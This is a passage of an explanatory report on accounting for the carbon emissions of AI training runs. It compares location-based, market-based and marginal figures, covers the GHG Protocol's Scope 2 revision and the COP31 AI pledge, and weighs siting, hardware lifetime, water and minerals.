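The best argument for market-based figures is that contracts can finance clean power plants. A wind developer borrows much of the cost of a new farm, and lenders want assurance that someone will buy the electricity, which a long contract with a large technology company provides. Contracts can also bring back old plants. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy power for 20 years from a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which had closed in 2019, and the owner announced that it would restart the reactor. Location-based figures give the buyer no special credit for such contracts, because every customer on the grid shares any change in the grid's average carbon intensity.

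Buying certificates from existing plants may not change emissions. Suppose a grid supplies 100 GWh a year, half from old dams and half from coal. If direct emissions are zero for the dams and 760 g/kWh for coal, the grid emits 38,000 tonnes a year, an average of 380 g/kWh. A data centre that uses 10 GWh buys certificates from the dams and reports zero emissions, but the dams and coal plants run as before. In the accounts, the other customers are left with 40 GWh of hydropower and 50 GWh of coal power, known as the residual mix, which has a carbon intensity of 422 g/kWh. If they use the grid average of 380 g/kWh instead, nobody reports the remaining 3,800 tonnes.

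Certificates can also come from electricity generated at different hours from those when the data centre uses it. A data centre that draws 10 megawatts around the clock uses 240 MWh a day. A solar farm that produces 30 megawatts for eight hours generates the same amount, so its certificates cover all of the data centre's use. But the farm can supply only 80 MWh of it directly, and the other 160 MWh come from the grid when the sun isn't shining. If the grid is at 400 g/kWh in those hours, this causes 64 tonnes of emissions a day, an average of 267 g for each kilowatt-hour the data centre uses. The farm's midday surplus displaces other generation, but it may not displace much on a grid that already has a lot of solar power.

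### The revision of the GHG Protocol's rules

The GHG Protocol began revising its electricity rules in 2022 and consulted the public on a draft from October 2025 to January 2026. The draft kept both figures but made the rules for the market-based one much stricter. Large organisations would have to match their consumption hour by hour with clean generation from somewhere that could plausibly deliver it to the site. At present, a company can match a data centre in Virginia with a wind farm in Texas, whose grid has only weak links to the rest of the country.

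For electricity that no contract covers, companies would use the residual mix or, if no figure for it exists, a fossil-fuel factor. The data centre with the solar contract would have to report at least 267 g/kWh instead of zero, unless the residual mix at night was cleaner than the grid average. The draft exempted smaller organisations from hourly matching and included a clause protecting existing contracts.

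The consultation drew about 1,100 responses. Trellis' *What's next for the GHG Protocol's Scope 2 overhaul* reports that only 22% of commenters, and only 12% of businesses, strongly favoured hourly matching. Opponents mainly worried that it would discourage companies from buying clean energy and would be hard to administer and audit. Many also wanted it to be optional. Companies, industry groups and consultants made up 62% of respondents, so the totals mostly reflect the views of organisations that would have to apply the rules or advise on them. Non-profits and academics were about evenly split.

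The dispute is partly about how purchases reduce emissions. GHG Protocol's *Independent Standard Board* (2026), a summary of the board's July meeting, describes two theories. Under the "Three Pillars" theory, purchases finance new clean capacity if they match consumption in time and place and support additional generation. Under the "Market Expansion" theory, loose rules bring in more buyers, whose money speeds up the growth of renewable energy worldwide.

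The new clean generation a matching rule causes depends on how much companies buy, multiplied by the share of purchases that leads to new generation. Suppose 20% of annually matched purchases lead to new generation, compared with 80% of hourly matched ones. The stricter hourly rule would then add more clean generation unless it cut purchases by more than three quarters. With shares of 40% and 50%, a cut of just over a fifth would be enough to make it add less than annual matching.

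There is little evidence so far to settle those percentages. John Powers, a former Schneider Electric executive, told Trellis that fewer businesses have signed solar and wind contracts this year, partly because they want clarity about the rules. But Powers also blames high prices, which data-centre companies have helped to push up, so the drop is weak evidence about the effect of hourly matching. The administrative objection looks weaker for the largest companies, because Google already tracks clean energy hourly with time-stamped certificates, according to *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy* (Stauffer, 2026).

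In an informal poll in July 2026, a supermajority of the board supported developing two separate market-based metrics, each with its own requirements and permitted claims. The board has not decided whether companies would have to report both. The new rules will be part of a joint standard with the International Organization for Standardization. GHG Protocol (2026) plans another consultation in the second quarter of 2027 and publication in the fourth quarter of 2028, rather than in 2027 as originally planned.

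Until then, developers can keep reporting zero emissions based on annual matching. To prepare for the new system, companies can report physical emissions, market-based emissions and the effects of their climate projects separately, without subtracting one from another.

Another standard-setter, the Science Based Targets initiative, may bring more transparency sooner. The initiative, which assesses companies' climate targets, has made hourly matching optional for now, but it will require major energy users to disclose how closely their consumption matches renewable generation hour by hour, as Wright (2026) reports in *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate ‘100% renewable’ tariffs*.

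### Average and marginal emissions

Respondents to the consultation also disagreed about the location-based method. Some argued that siting operations on cleaner grids has a real impact on emissions, while others doubted that it leads to meaningful reductions. The doubters have a point, because a grid average covers all the plants on the grid, but only some of them produce more when a new customer adds demand.

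The emissions caused by one more unit of demand are called marginal emissions. They can be very different from the average on a mostly nuclear grid. Take the earlier hypothetical grid with 65% nuclear, 20% hydropower, 10% wind and 5% gas, and suppose it generates 1,000 MWh in an hour. The example run then adds its 3.2 megawatts. The reactors and wind turbines cost little to run and are already producing all they can, and the dams have no water to spare, so a gas plant supplies the difference:

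| In one hour | Without the run | With the run |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, hydropower and wind (MWh) | 950 | 950 |
| Gas (MWh) | 50 | 53.2 |
| Emissions (tonnes) | 32.9 | 34.4 |
| Average carbon intensity (g/kWh) | 32.9 | 34.3 |

The grid's average carbon intensity hardly changes, but the run has added 3.2 MWh of demand and about 1.5 tonnes of emissions, or 460 g/kWh. For the whole 1.6 GWh, emissions are 53 tonnes at the grid's average intensity and 736 tonnes at the marginal intensity.

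If the grid exports electricity, the added emissions may occur abroad. The run uses power that a neighbouring country would have bought, and a plant there has to make up for it. Emissions inside the exporting country stay the same, so its average shows no trace of the change. The result depends on which plant responds:

| What meets the extra demand | Marginal carbon intensity (g/kWh) | Added by the example run (tonnes) |
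|---|---|---|
| A reactor that would otherwise have reduced its output | 6 | 10 |
| Half such a reactor, half a gas plant | 233 | 373 |
| A gas plant, at home or abroad | 460 | 736 |
| A coal plant abroad | 920 | 1,472 |

France could be in any of these positions, depending on the hour. It is nearly always a net exporter, so the immediate effect of extra demand is often a fall in exports. Meeting extra demand with Swedish hydropower has a similar but delayed effect, because the extra water a dam releases today to supply a data centre cannot generate power for Sweden or its neighbours later.

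European grids are connected, so the same gas or coal plant can respond to extra demand in several countries. While the lines between countries have spare capacity, a training run could cause nearly the same additional emissions in France as in Poland, even though Poland's average carbon intensity is 15 times France's. When the lines are full, each country relies more on its own plants, and the additional emissions can differ more.

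Nobody can measure marginal emissions directly, because that would require knowing what each plant would have done without the extra demand. Analysts estimate them from past changes in demand and output, or with a model of the grid. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency's greenhouse gas equivalencies calculator has used a national marginal rate of about 700 g of CO2 per kilowatt-hour for electricity savings, and an average rate of about 390 g for consumption. At 700 g/kWh, the example run would add 1,120 tonnes, compared with 614 tonnes at Ember's US average. Actual marginal rates vary by region and hour.

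The emissions avoided by buying clean power also depend on which generation it displaces. If a new wind farm generates 1.6 GWh and displaces coal power, it avoids about 1,450 tonnes of emissions. If it displaces gas, it avoids about 720 tonnes, and if it displaces other wind farms, it avoids almost nothing. Under market-based accounting, the buyer's electricity emissions are zero in all three cases.

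This is why some critics of hourly matching want buyers to get credit for clean power on fossil-heavy grids, even where they have no operations. Gavin McCormick of the non-profit WattTime told Trellis that there are "cheap but more impactful options" than either side's proposal. The GHG Protocol is considering such effects as "consequential accounting". ESG Today's *GHG Protocol Releases Draft Update to Framework for Reporting Scope 2 Emissions* explains that separating them from ordinary inventories would help keep companies' reported emissions comparable.

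### New power plants and old ones

The marginal values above assume that the set of power plants stays the same. That is reasonable for one three-week run, but a data centre that hosts successive runs for 15 years gives investors a reason to build new plants. Its long-run marginal emissions include the effect of the plants that open, or stay open, because of its demand.

Suppose that 70% of a new data centre's demand is eventually met by new wind power and 30% by more gas power. Its long-run marginal carbon intensity would be 0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 460 = 146 g/kWh, less than a third of the value for gas alone, and the run's 1.6 GWh would cause 234 tonnes of emissions. With the proportions reversed, the carbon intensity would be 326 g/kWh and the run would cause 521 tonnes. The long-run value is more relevant to a permanent site, but it is less certain because it depends on a forecast of what investors,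 utilities and governments will do.

Demand from data centres can also keep old fossil plants open. Georgia Power, an electric utility in the southern United States, won its regulator's approval in 2025 to run coal units into the 2030s that it had planned to close. It cited fast-growing demand, mostly from data centres. By contrast, a data-centre company's contract is bringing back a low-carbon plant at Three Mile Island.

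These cases show that both effects are real, but not which is larger overall. Utilities have other reasons to delay closures, such as slow construction of replacements, and they may overestimate future demand. National statistics don't show which effect is larger either. For example, the 15% coal share in the Harvard study of US data centres includes power from plants that would have run anyway.

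The supply of clean power may also grow too slowly to meet demand. If data-centre companies outbid other buyers for a limited number of wind and solar projects, as the rising prices suggest, some of their contracts will replace other buyers' contracts rather than add new capacity. A contract for a plant that would not otherwise have been built is much better evidence of a reduction in emissions than a certificate from a plant that already had a buyer.

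### Which figure answers which question

| Question | Suitable figure |
|---|---|
| What share of the grid's emissions belongs to this run? | Location-based |
| What clean electricity has the developer paid for? | Market-based, with details of the contracts |
| Which of two past runs used lower-carbon electricity? | Location-based, with the same kind of factor for both |
| How would emissions change if this run went ahead? | Short-run marginal |
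| How would emissions change if a company built a data centre here? | Long-run marginal |

Of the published figures for Llama 4, 1,999 tonnes is therefore the better one to compare with BLOOM or Lucie, despite its omissions. Market-based accounting would give zero for any two models whose electricity use was fully matched by green power purchases, even if one used a hundred times as much electricity as the other.

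The embodied share should also be calculated with the location-based figure. The 32 tonnes assigned to the example run are a share of past manufacturing emissions, just as the location-based figure is a share of the grid's emissions. Adding them to 736 tonnes of marginal emissions from gas would give an embodied share of 4% on a mostly nuclear grid, but the total would combine allocated past emissions with emissions caused by the run. A consistent estimate of the run's consequences would count only the additional hardware bought because of it. That might be none for a short run on existing servers, or a whole cluster for a company that is expanding.

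### The pledge launched at COP31

The UN climate conference in Antalya, COP31, produced a voluntary pledge on AI's environmental impact. Türkiye, the host, launched it with the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's technology agency, on 16 November 2026. COP31's *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge* asks governments, companies and other organisations to act in four areas:

- powering AI with more zero- and low-emission energy and building more efficient data centres
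- applying recognised environmental standards when developing or buying AI, and reusing and recycling hardware
- supporting the assessment and reporting of AI's environmental impacts
- providing money, computing and training for AI projects on climate, especially in developing countries

The text calls these objectives "voluntary and non-prescriptive" and creates no new obligations. Governments can also choose optional commitments in an annex, such as gradually requiring AI infrastructure to run on low-emission energy or asking AI providers to disclose energy data.

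The pledge had 90 endorsements at its launch, according to *COP31 AI pledge draws little support from US tech giants* (2026). Nine countries endorsed it, of which South Korea was the only large one, and Alibaba was the only big technology company to do so. Meta, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Türkiye's industry minister instead counted 80 endorsements and 271 specific commitments, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Antalya Yapay Zeka Taahhüdü'ne 80 destek beyanı, 271 somut taahhüt* (2026). The pledge remains open for signature until COP32 at the end of 2027.

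Amazon declined to comment on the pledge but pointed to its own new target of cutting the carbon intensity of its electricity by 65% between 2019 and 2030. If that target uses market-based accounting, the company could meet it partly with certificates from existing plants.

The pledge has a similar gap, as its main text doesn't specify an accounting method for low-emission energy. ITU (2026) expects the annual climate conferences to track progress until 2030, and World Resources Institute's *Antalya AI Pledge Must Turn Climate Ambition into Accountability* (2026) calls for the pledge to bring accountability. Without a specified method, a signatory could count purchased certificates as progress while its data centres continued to draw on the same power plants.

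## Deciding where to train

For a developer who can still choose a site, the question is whether cleaner electricity saves more emissions than any additional hardware causes. A move to a cleaner grid reduces emissions if

**electricity used × difference in carbon intensity > added embodied emissions**

With electricity in gigawatt-hours and carbon intensity in g/kWh, both sides are in tonnes. Moving the example run from the average US grid to the French one cuts electricity emissions by 1.6 × (384 − 41) = 549 tonnes. The added embodied emissions depend on whether the developer uses existing machines, builds a new data centre, or scraps working servers to move.

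### When a move pays

If both data centres already exist and the cleaner one has free GPUs, no new hardware is needed, so moving the run adds no embodied emissions. Any cut in emissions from electricity then justifies the move, even the 10-tonne difference between France and Sweden. Copying 10 terabytes of training text takes about 600 kWh, less than 0.05% of the run's electricity, even at 0.06 kWh per gigabyte, a high estimate for modern networks.

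The benefit of moving is smaller if another customer uses the American GPUs for work that would not otherwise have happened, because those GPUs continue to cause emissions.

An expanding company has to buy new servers wherever it builds, so their manufacture doesn't affect the comparison between sites. The building's emissions may differ slightly, but its share for the example run is only about 10 tonnes. The choice therefore depends mainly on electricity, and the relevant carbon intensity is the average over the building's life. If Poland's carbon intensity fell by 8% a year from 612 g/kWh, it would average about 364 g/kWh over 15 years, still nine times France's current level.

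Building a new site is harder to justify when an existing one has spare capacity. The run's share of the emissions from making the new servers and building is about 42 tonnes, so the new site's electricity has to be at least 26 g/kWh cleaner than the existing site's to offset them.

Deciding whether to replace a server early means comparing the new server's emissions, including manufacture, with the old server's emissions from electricity alone. Huang, Zhu and Gandhi illustrate this with storage drives in *The case for accurate lifetime accounting in carbon metrics*. A new drive emits 7.86 units a year, counting its electricity and its manufacture spread over seven years. It should replace an old drive whose electricity emits 8 units a year, but not one whose electricity emits 7. The emissions from making the old drives are left out because they have already occurred.

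The same test works for servers in different countries:

| Keep the existing servers (g per GPU-hour) | Buy new servers elsewhere (g per GPU-hour) | Lower emissions |
|---|---|---|
| United States: 614 | France: 66 + 32 = 98 | Move |
| France: 66 | Sweden: 56 + 32 = 88 | Stay |

Scrapping servers to move training to a cleaner grid reduces total emissions only if the grids' carbon intensities differ by more than 20 g/kWh, the break-even carbon intensity of the example run. Under other assumptions about the servers' lifetime and utilisation, this threshold ranges from 5 to 41 g/kWh. The threshold doesn't depend on how many years the old servers have left, because a longer remaining life increases both the wasted manufacturing emissions and the amount of electricity use that moves to the cleaner grid.

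Shipping the old servers is usually better than scrapping them. A lorry emits about 100 g per tonne-kilometre, so carrying a 130 kg server 1,500 km emits about 20 kg, or 2.5 kg per GPU. Making a replacement emits 679 kg per GPU.

All these savings are based on average carbon intensities, and ranking locations by marginal emissions could give quite different results. Sukprasert, Bashir and colleagues (2024), in *On the Implications of Choosing Average versus Marginal Carbon Intensity Signals*, found very little correlation between average and marginal intensities across 65 regions.

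### Moving or keeping the hardware longer

The best way to cut a run's footprint depends on the grid it starts from. The table gives the tonnes each measure would save for the example run, with the percentage of its total footprint in brackets:

| Measure | Starting in the United States | Starting in France |
|---|---|---|
| Move to France | 549 (85%) | – |
| Move to Sweden | 558 (86%) | 10 (10%) |
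| Lower the PUE from 1.25 to 1.10 | 74 (11%) | 8 (8%) |
| Double the servers' life from 4 to 8 years | 16 (2.5%) | 16 (16%) |
| Raise utilisation from 60% to 85% | 9 (1.5%) | 9 (10%) |

For training in the United States, moving to a country with lower-carbon electricity reduces the footprint far more than any other measure. In France, keeping the servers for twice as long saves more than moving to Sweden, and using them more fully saves about as much. Léobet and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the supercomputer Jean Zay, where they expect further cuts to depend increasingly on longer hardware life, reuse and cleaner GPU manufacture.

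The 16 tonnes assume that new servers would need as much electricity as the old ones. In practice they usually need less for the same work, and keeping the old ones gives up that saving. If making the replacements adds 32 tonnes, old servers are the better choice only while

**reduction in electricity use from new servers < break-even carbon intensity ÷ carbon intensity of the grid**

For the example run, the limit is 20 ÷ 384 = 5% in the United States, 49% in France and 57% in Sweden. Almost any new generation of GPUs saves more than 5%, so keeping servers for longer could easily raise emissions on the average American grid. The 56% reduction that Wang and colleagues estimated for switching from A100s to H100s would just justify replacement in France and roughly break even in Sweden.

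How long hardware stays in use also depends on software. An abstract in *LOCO 2026 Lightning Talk Abstracts* (2026) argues that software often makes usable hardware obsolete, because new versions need more memory without adding features to match. Similarly, a working GPU in an AI server could become obsolete if new training software no longer supports it or models no longer fit in its memory.

Clean electricity can't cut emissions very deeply unless hardware is also cleaner to make or lasts longer. *The Data Centre Sector*, a summary by the French think tank The Shift Project, gives an illustrative case in which the world's data centres cut emissions by 90% while using 1,000 terawatt-hours a year. Electricity would have to average 25 g/kWh, and manufacture could cause only 5% of emissions. At 25 g/kWh, manufacture would cause 44% of the example run's emissions. Reducing that share to 5% would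 require cutting manufacturing emissions per kilowatt-hour used by a factor of fifteen.

### The dispute over sunk carbon

Researchers disagree about whether the emissions from making existing hardware should influence where work runs. The answer can change the choice of site when the sites have servers of different ages. Suppose a developer can use five-year-old servers in France or new ones in Sweden, and both need 1.6 GWh. If the accounts spread manufacture over four years, the French servers have no embodied emissions left to assign:

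| | Old servers in France | New servers in Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity (tonnes) | 66 | 56 |
| Assigned manufacture (tonnes) | 0 | 32 |
| Total in the accounts (tonnes) | 66 | 88 |

The accounts favour France. But the Swedish servers already exist, so choosing France leaves their manufacturing emissions unchanged and adds 10 tonnes from electricity.

In *The Sunk Carbon Fallacy*, Bashir, Gohil and colleagues (2024) make this argument against Software Carbon Intensity, a standard that adds a share of the server's embodied emissions to a job's electricity emissions. They compare an older and a newer Intel processor, in grams per unit of performance per year. The older one has 0.11 g of embodied emissions and 0.83 g from electricity, and the newer one has 0.45 g embodied and 0.56 g from electricity. The standard therefore favours the older processor, at 0.94 g against 1.01 g. But the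 embodied emissions of both processors have already occurred, so the data centre's real total includes both, whichever one runs the job. That total is 1.39 g if the job runs on the older processor, 24% more than the 1.12 g if it runs on the newer one.

In a simulated MIT data centre with 740 servers, some of them 17 years old, choosing servers by the standard raised emissions by up to nearly 30%. The effect disappears when the data centre is completely full or empty, because there is no choice to make, or when all the servers are alike. Many AI clusters consist of identical machines, so the mistake would rarely matter within one cluster.

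Their argument applies only to the use of existing servers. When a company decides what to buy, they agree that embodied emissions should count.

The main objection is that using hardware leads companies to buy more of it. Han, Kakadia and colleagues (2025) point out that cloud companies buy enough hardware for the busiest hours, so work done then increases the number of servers they need. Their paper, *Fair-CO2*, divides the embodied emissions among users with the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what each user adds over every order in which users could arrive.

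For example, suppose one job needs 1,000 GPUs by day and another needs 400 for equally long at night. If the day job arrives first, it requires 1,000 GPUs and the night job adds none. If the night job arrives first, it requires 400 and the day job adds 600. Averaged over both orders, the day job accounts for 800 GPUs and the night job for 200. At 679 kg per GPU, their shares are 543 and 136 tonnes, compared with 485 and 194 if emissions were divided by GPU-hours alone. Running at quiet times reduces a job's share under this method, but a training run that needs its GPUs day and night can't avoid the peak.

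*Advancing Environmental Sustainability in Data Centers via Carbon Depreciation Models* (Ji, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proposes assigning more of a server's embodied emissions to its early years, as does *Core Hours and Carbon Credits*. In one version, the first of five years carries 40% of the total, instead of the 20% it would carry under an even split, and the last carries about 5%. Work that isn't urgent then goes to old servers. The paper reports emission cuts of 28 to 57%, depending on the assumed lifetimes.

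A server's embodied emissions are usually spread evenly over its lifetime. Bashir and colleagues criticise this method for favouring old servers, whereas Ji and colleagues criticise it for favouring new ones. Both can happen. Bashir and colleagues' simulation assumed electricity at 10 g/kWh, so the lower embodied emissions of some old processors could outweigh the emissions from their higher electricity use. Ji and colleagues compared GPU servers at 188 g/kWh, where the new machine's lower electricity use mattered more.

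Counting embodied emissions may also influence manufacturers. A 2023 post on the blog of SIGARCH, an association of computer architecture researchers, argues that counting them reduces demand for carbon-intensive products and signals to suppliers that they should cut emissions. This is a good reason to count them when designing or buying hardware, but it helps little in choosing between two existing clusters.

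For a single run on spare GPUs, the sunk-carbon argument is stronger, because three weeks of use will hardly change what the operator buys. A developer who reserves thousands of GPUs for several years is in effect ordering hardware, and should count the emissions from making it. Second-hand GPUs are an intermediate case. *DumpsterCluster* (2026), a paper on running language models on discarded GPUs, reports one result with no embodied emissions and another that spreads them over a longer hardware life.

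The dispute matters little for most choices between countries. It affects at most 32 tonnes of the example run's footprint, so it can reverse the choice only between grids whose carbon intensities are within 20 g/kWh of each other.

### Water and minerals

A site with low emissions can still use a lot of water. López-Rauhut and colleagues calculated the water that developing the speech model Moshi would have consumed in six countries, by evaporation or otherwise:

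| Country | Emissions from electricity (tonnes) | Water consumed (million litres) |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 183 | 26.9 |
| France | 213 | 18.5 |
| United States | 2,010 | 13.1 |
| Australia | 2,900 | 16.7 |
| China | 2,900 | 24.9 |
| Poland | 3,200 | 6.9 |

Power plants account for about 94% of the French figure, and data centre cooling accounts for the rest. Hydroelectric dams lose water through evaporation from their reservoirs, and nuclear plants lose it from their cooling systems. Sweden relies heavily on both kinds of power, while Poland has little of either. But there is no general trade-off between carbon and water, since China is high on both.

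At the scale of the example run, moving training from Poland to Sweden saves 923 tonnes of emissions and uses an extra 6.1 million litres of water, or about 7 litres for each kilogram of emissions saved. Moving from France to Sweden uses about 270 extra litres for each kilogram saved, so water use is a reasonable reason to stay in France.

The water figures are much less certain than the carbon ones. López-Rauhut and colleagues use 3.34 litres per kilowatt-hour for French electricity, while Léobet and colleagues cite 0.86 from the electricity company EDF. At the lower value, Moshi's water consumption in France would fall from 18.5 to about 5.5 million litres, less than the figure for Poland. The two sources may count evaporation from reservoirs differently, so comparing EDF's value for France with a value for Poland from another method would be unfair.

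The source of the water also matters, because a litre that evaporates in the wet north of Sweden does less harm than one taken from a dry river basin in summer. Jean Zay isn't in a water-stressed area, and its cooling consumes only 0.07 litres per kilowatt-hour. Léobet and colleagues put the on-site consumption for training Lucie 7B at 76,000 litres, but this seems to assign the whole site's evaporation to the H100 section. Allocating the water in proportion to electricity use gives about 36,000 litres. Neither study includes the water used to make chips, which doesn't depend on where the servers run.

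Moving a training run barely reduces mineral depletion. Life-cycle assessments measure this depletion in kilograms of antimony equivalent, a unit that weights each material by its scarcity. Moshi's total was 8.2 kg, about as much as for 6,600 smartphones, and the hardware caused 97% of it. Power supplies were the largest source, ahead of memory and GPUs. These figures also include some fossil resources used in manufacturing.

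Keeping the servers for eight years instead of four would cut Moshi's mineral depletion by 48%. Using hardware longer therefore helps even in the United States, where it saves little carbon. This benefit may have to be weighed against the lower electricity use of new machines.

### What prevents work from moving

The first constraint on moving training to a country with cleaner electricity is the number of idle GPUs there. Suppose a company has 10,000 GPUs in the United States and 1,000 in France, all busy 60% of the time. On average, 400 French GPUs are idle, enough to take over the work of 400 of the 6,000 busy ones in the United States. Moving that work cuts its electricity emissions by 89%, but the company's total electricity emissions fall by only 6%. The actual reduction would be smaller, because operators keep some GPUs in reserve for failures and a large training run needs all its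 GPUs in one place.

Companies have rarely moved work to reduce emissions. In 2024, Bashir and colleagues could point to only one example among the largest cloud companies.

GPU prices are likely to matter more than electricity prices. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, the example run costs $2 million. Its electricity costs about $96,000 at $60 per megawatt-hour, so cheap hydropower can lower the total by a few percent at most. If GPUs cost 10% more in France than in the United States, moving the run there would add $200,000, or about $365 per tonne of emissions saved. Paying the same premium to move from France to Sweden would cost about $21,000 per tonne.

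The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts transfers of personal data out of the European Economic Area, but companies can move such data within it. Moving training from Poland, where electricity is coal-heavy, to France, Sweden or Norway, where it is clean, therefore faces comparatively few legal barriers, although contracts and national rules for health or defence data can be stricter.

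The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, so a training run there may have to use less efficient hardware and more electricity. Multiplying 1.6 GWh by China's carbon intensity could therefore understate the run's emissions.

### Grid connections and new projects

New data centres on clean grids would relieve the shortage of capacity, but they need large grid connections. Data centres already use over 20% of Ireland's electricity, according to The Shift Project. It estimates that their share in France could rise from 2% to 7.5% by 2035 if announced projects go ahead. Connections that France approves now will reach full capacity only around 2035.

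The Shift Project warns that the growth of data centres in France could take electricity the country needs to replace fossil fuels in other sectors. If data centres delayed the switch to electric cars and heat pumps, higher emissions from transport and heating would offset part of the emissions saved on training. France exports a great deal of electricity today, so this is more a risk for the next decade than a reason to avoid the country now.

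In May 2025, Mistral AI, Nvidia, the French public investment bank Bpifrance and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX announced a campus near Paris with a planned capacity of 1.4 gigawatts. At full power all year, it would use about 12.3 terawatt-hours, or 2.7% of France's current electricity consumption. Generating this electricity would cause 0.5 million tonnes of emissions a year at France's average carbon intensity and 4.7 million at the United States average.

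Companies are also planning AI data centres in the Nordic countries. In July 2025, the British company Nscale and the Norwegian group Aker announced a site near Narvik in northern Norway, with OpenAI as the intended first customer. It was to start with 230 megawatts and run on hydropower. Mistral AI announced in February 2026 that it would invest €1.2 billion in data centres in Sweden, starting with a site in Borlänge. Swedish electricity has a lower carbon intensity than French electricity, but this is a minor advantage for a company that could train in either country. A site that is ready sooner or keeps its servers busier could easily matter more.

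Northern Norway's power lines to the south have limited capacity, so some of its hydropower can't reach customers elsewhere. A data centre that uses this surplus takes less clean electricity away from other countries than one in a region with strong export links. This advantage shrinks with each large new customer and ends when the surplus is gone.
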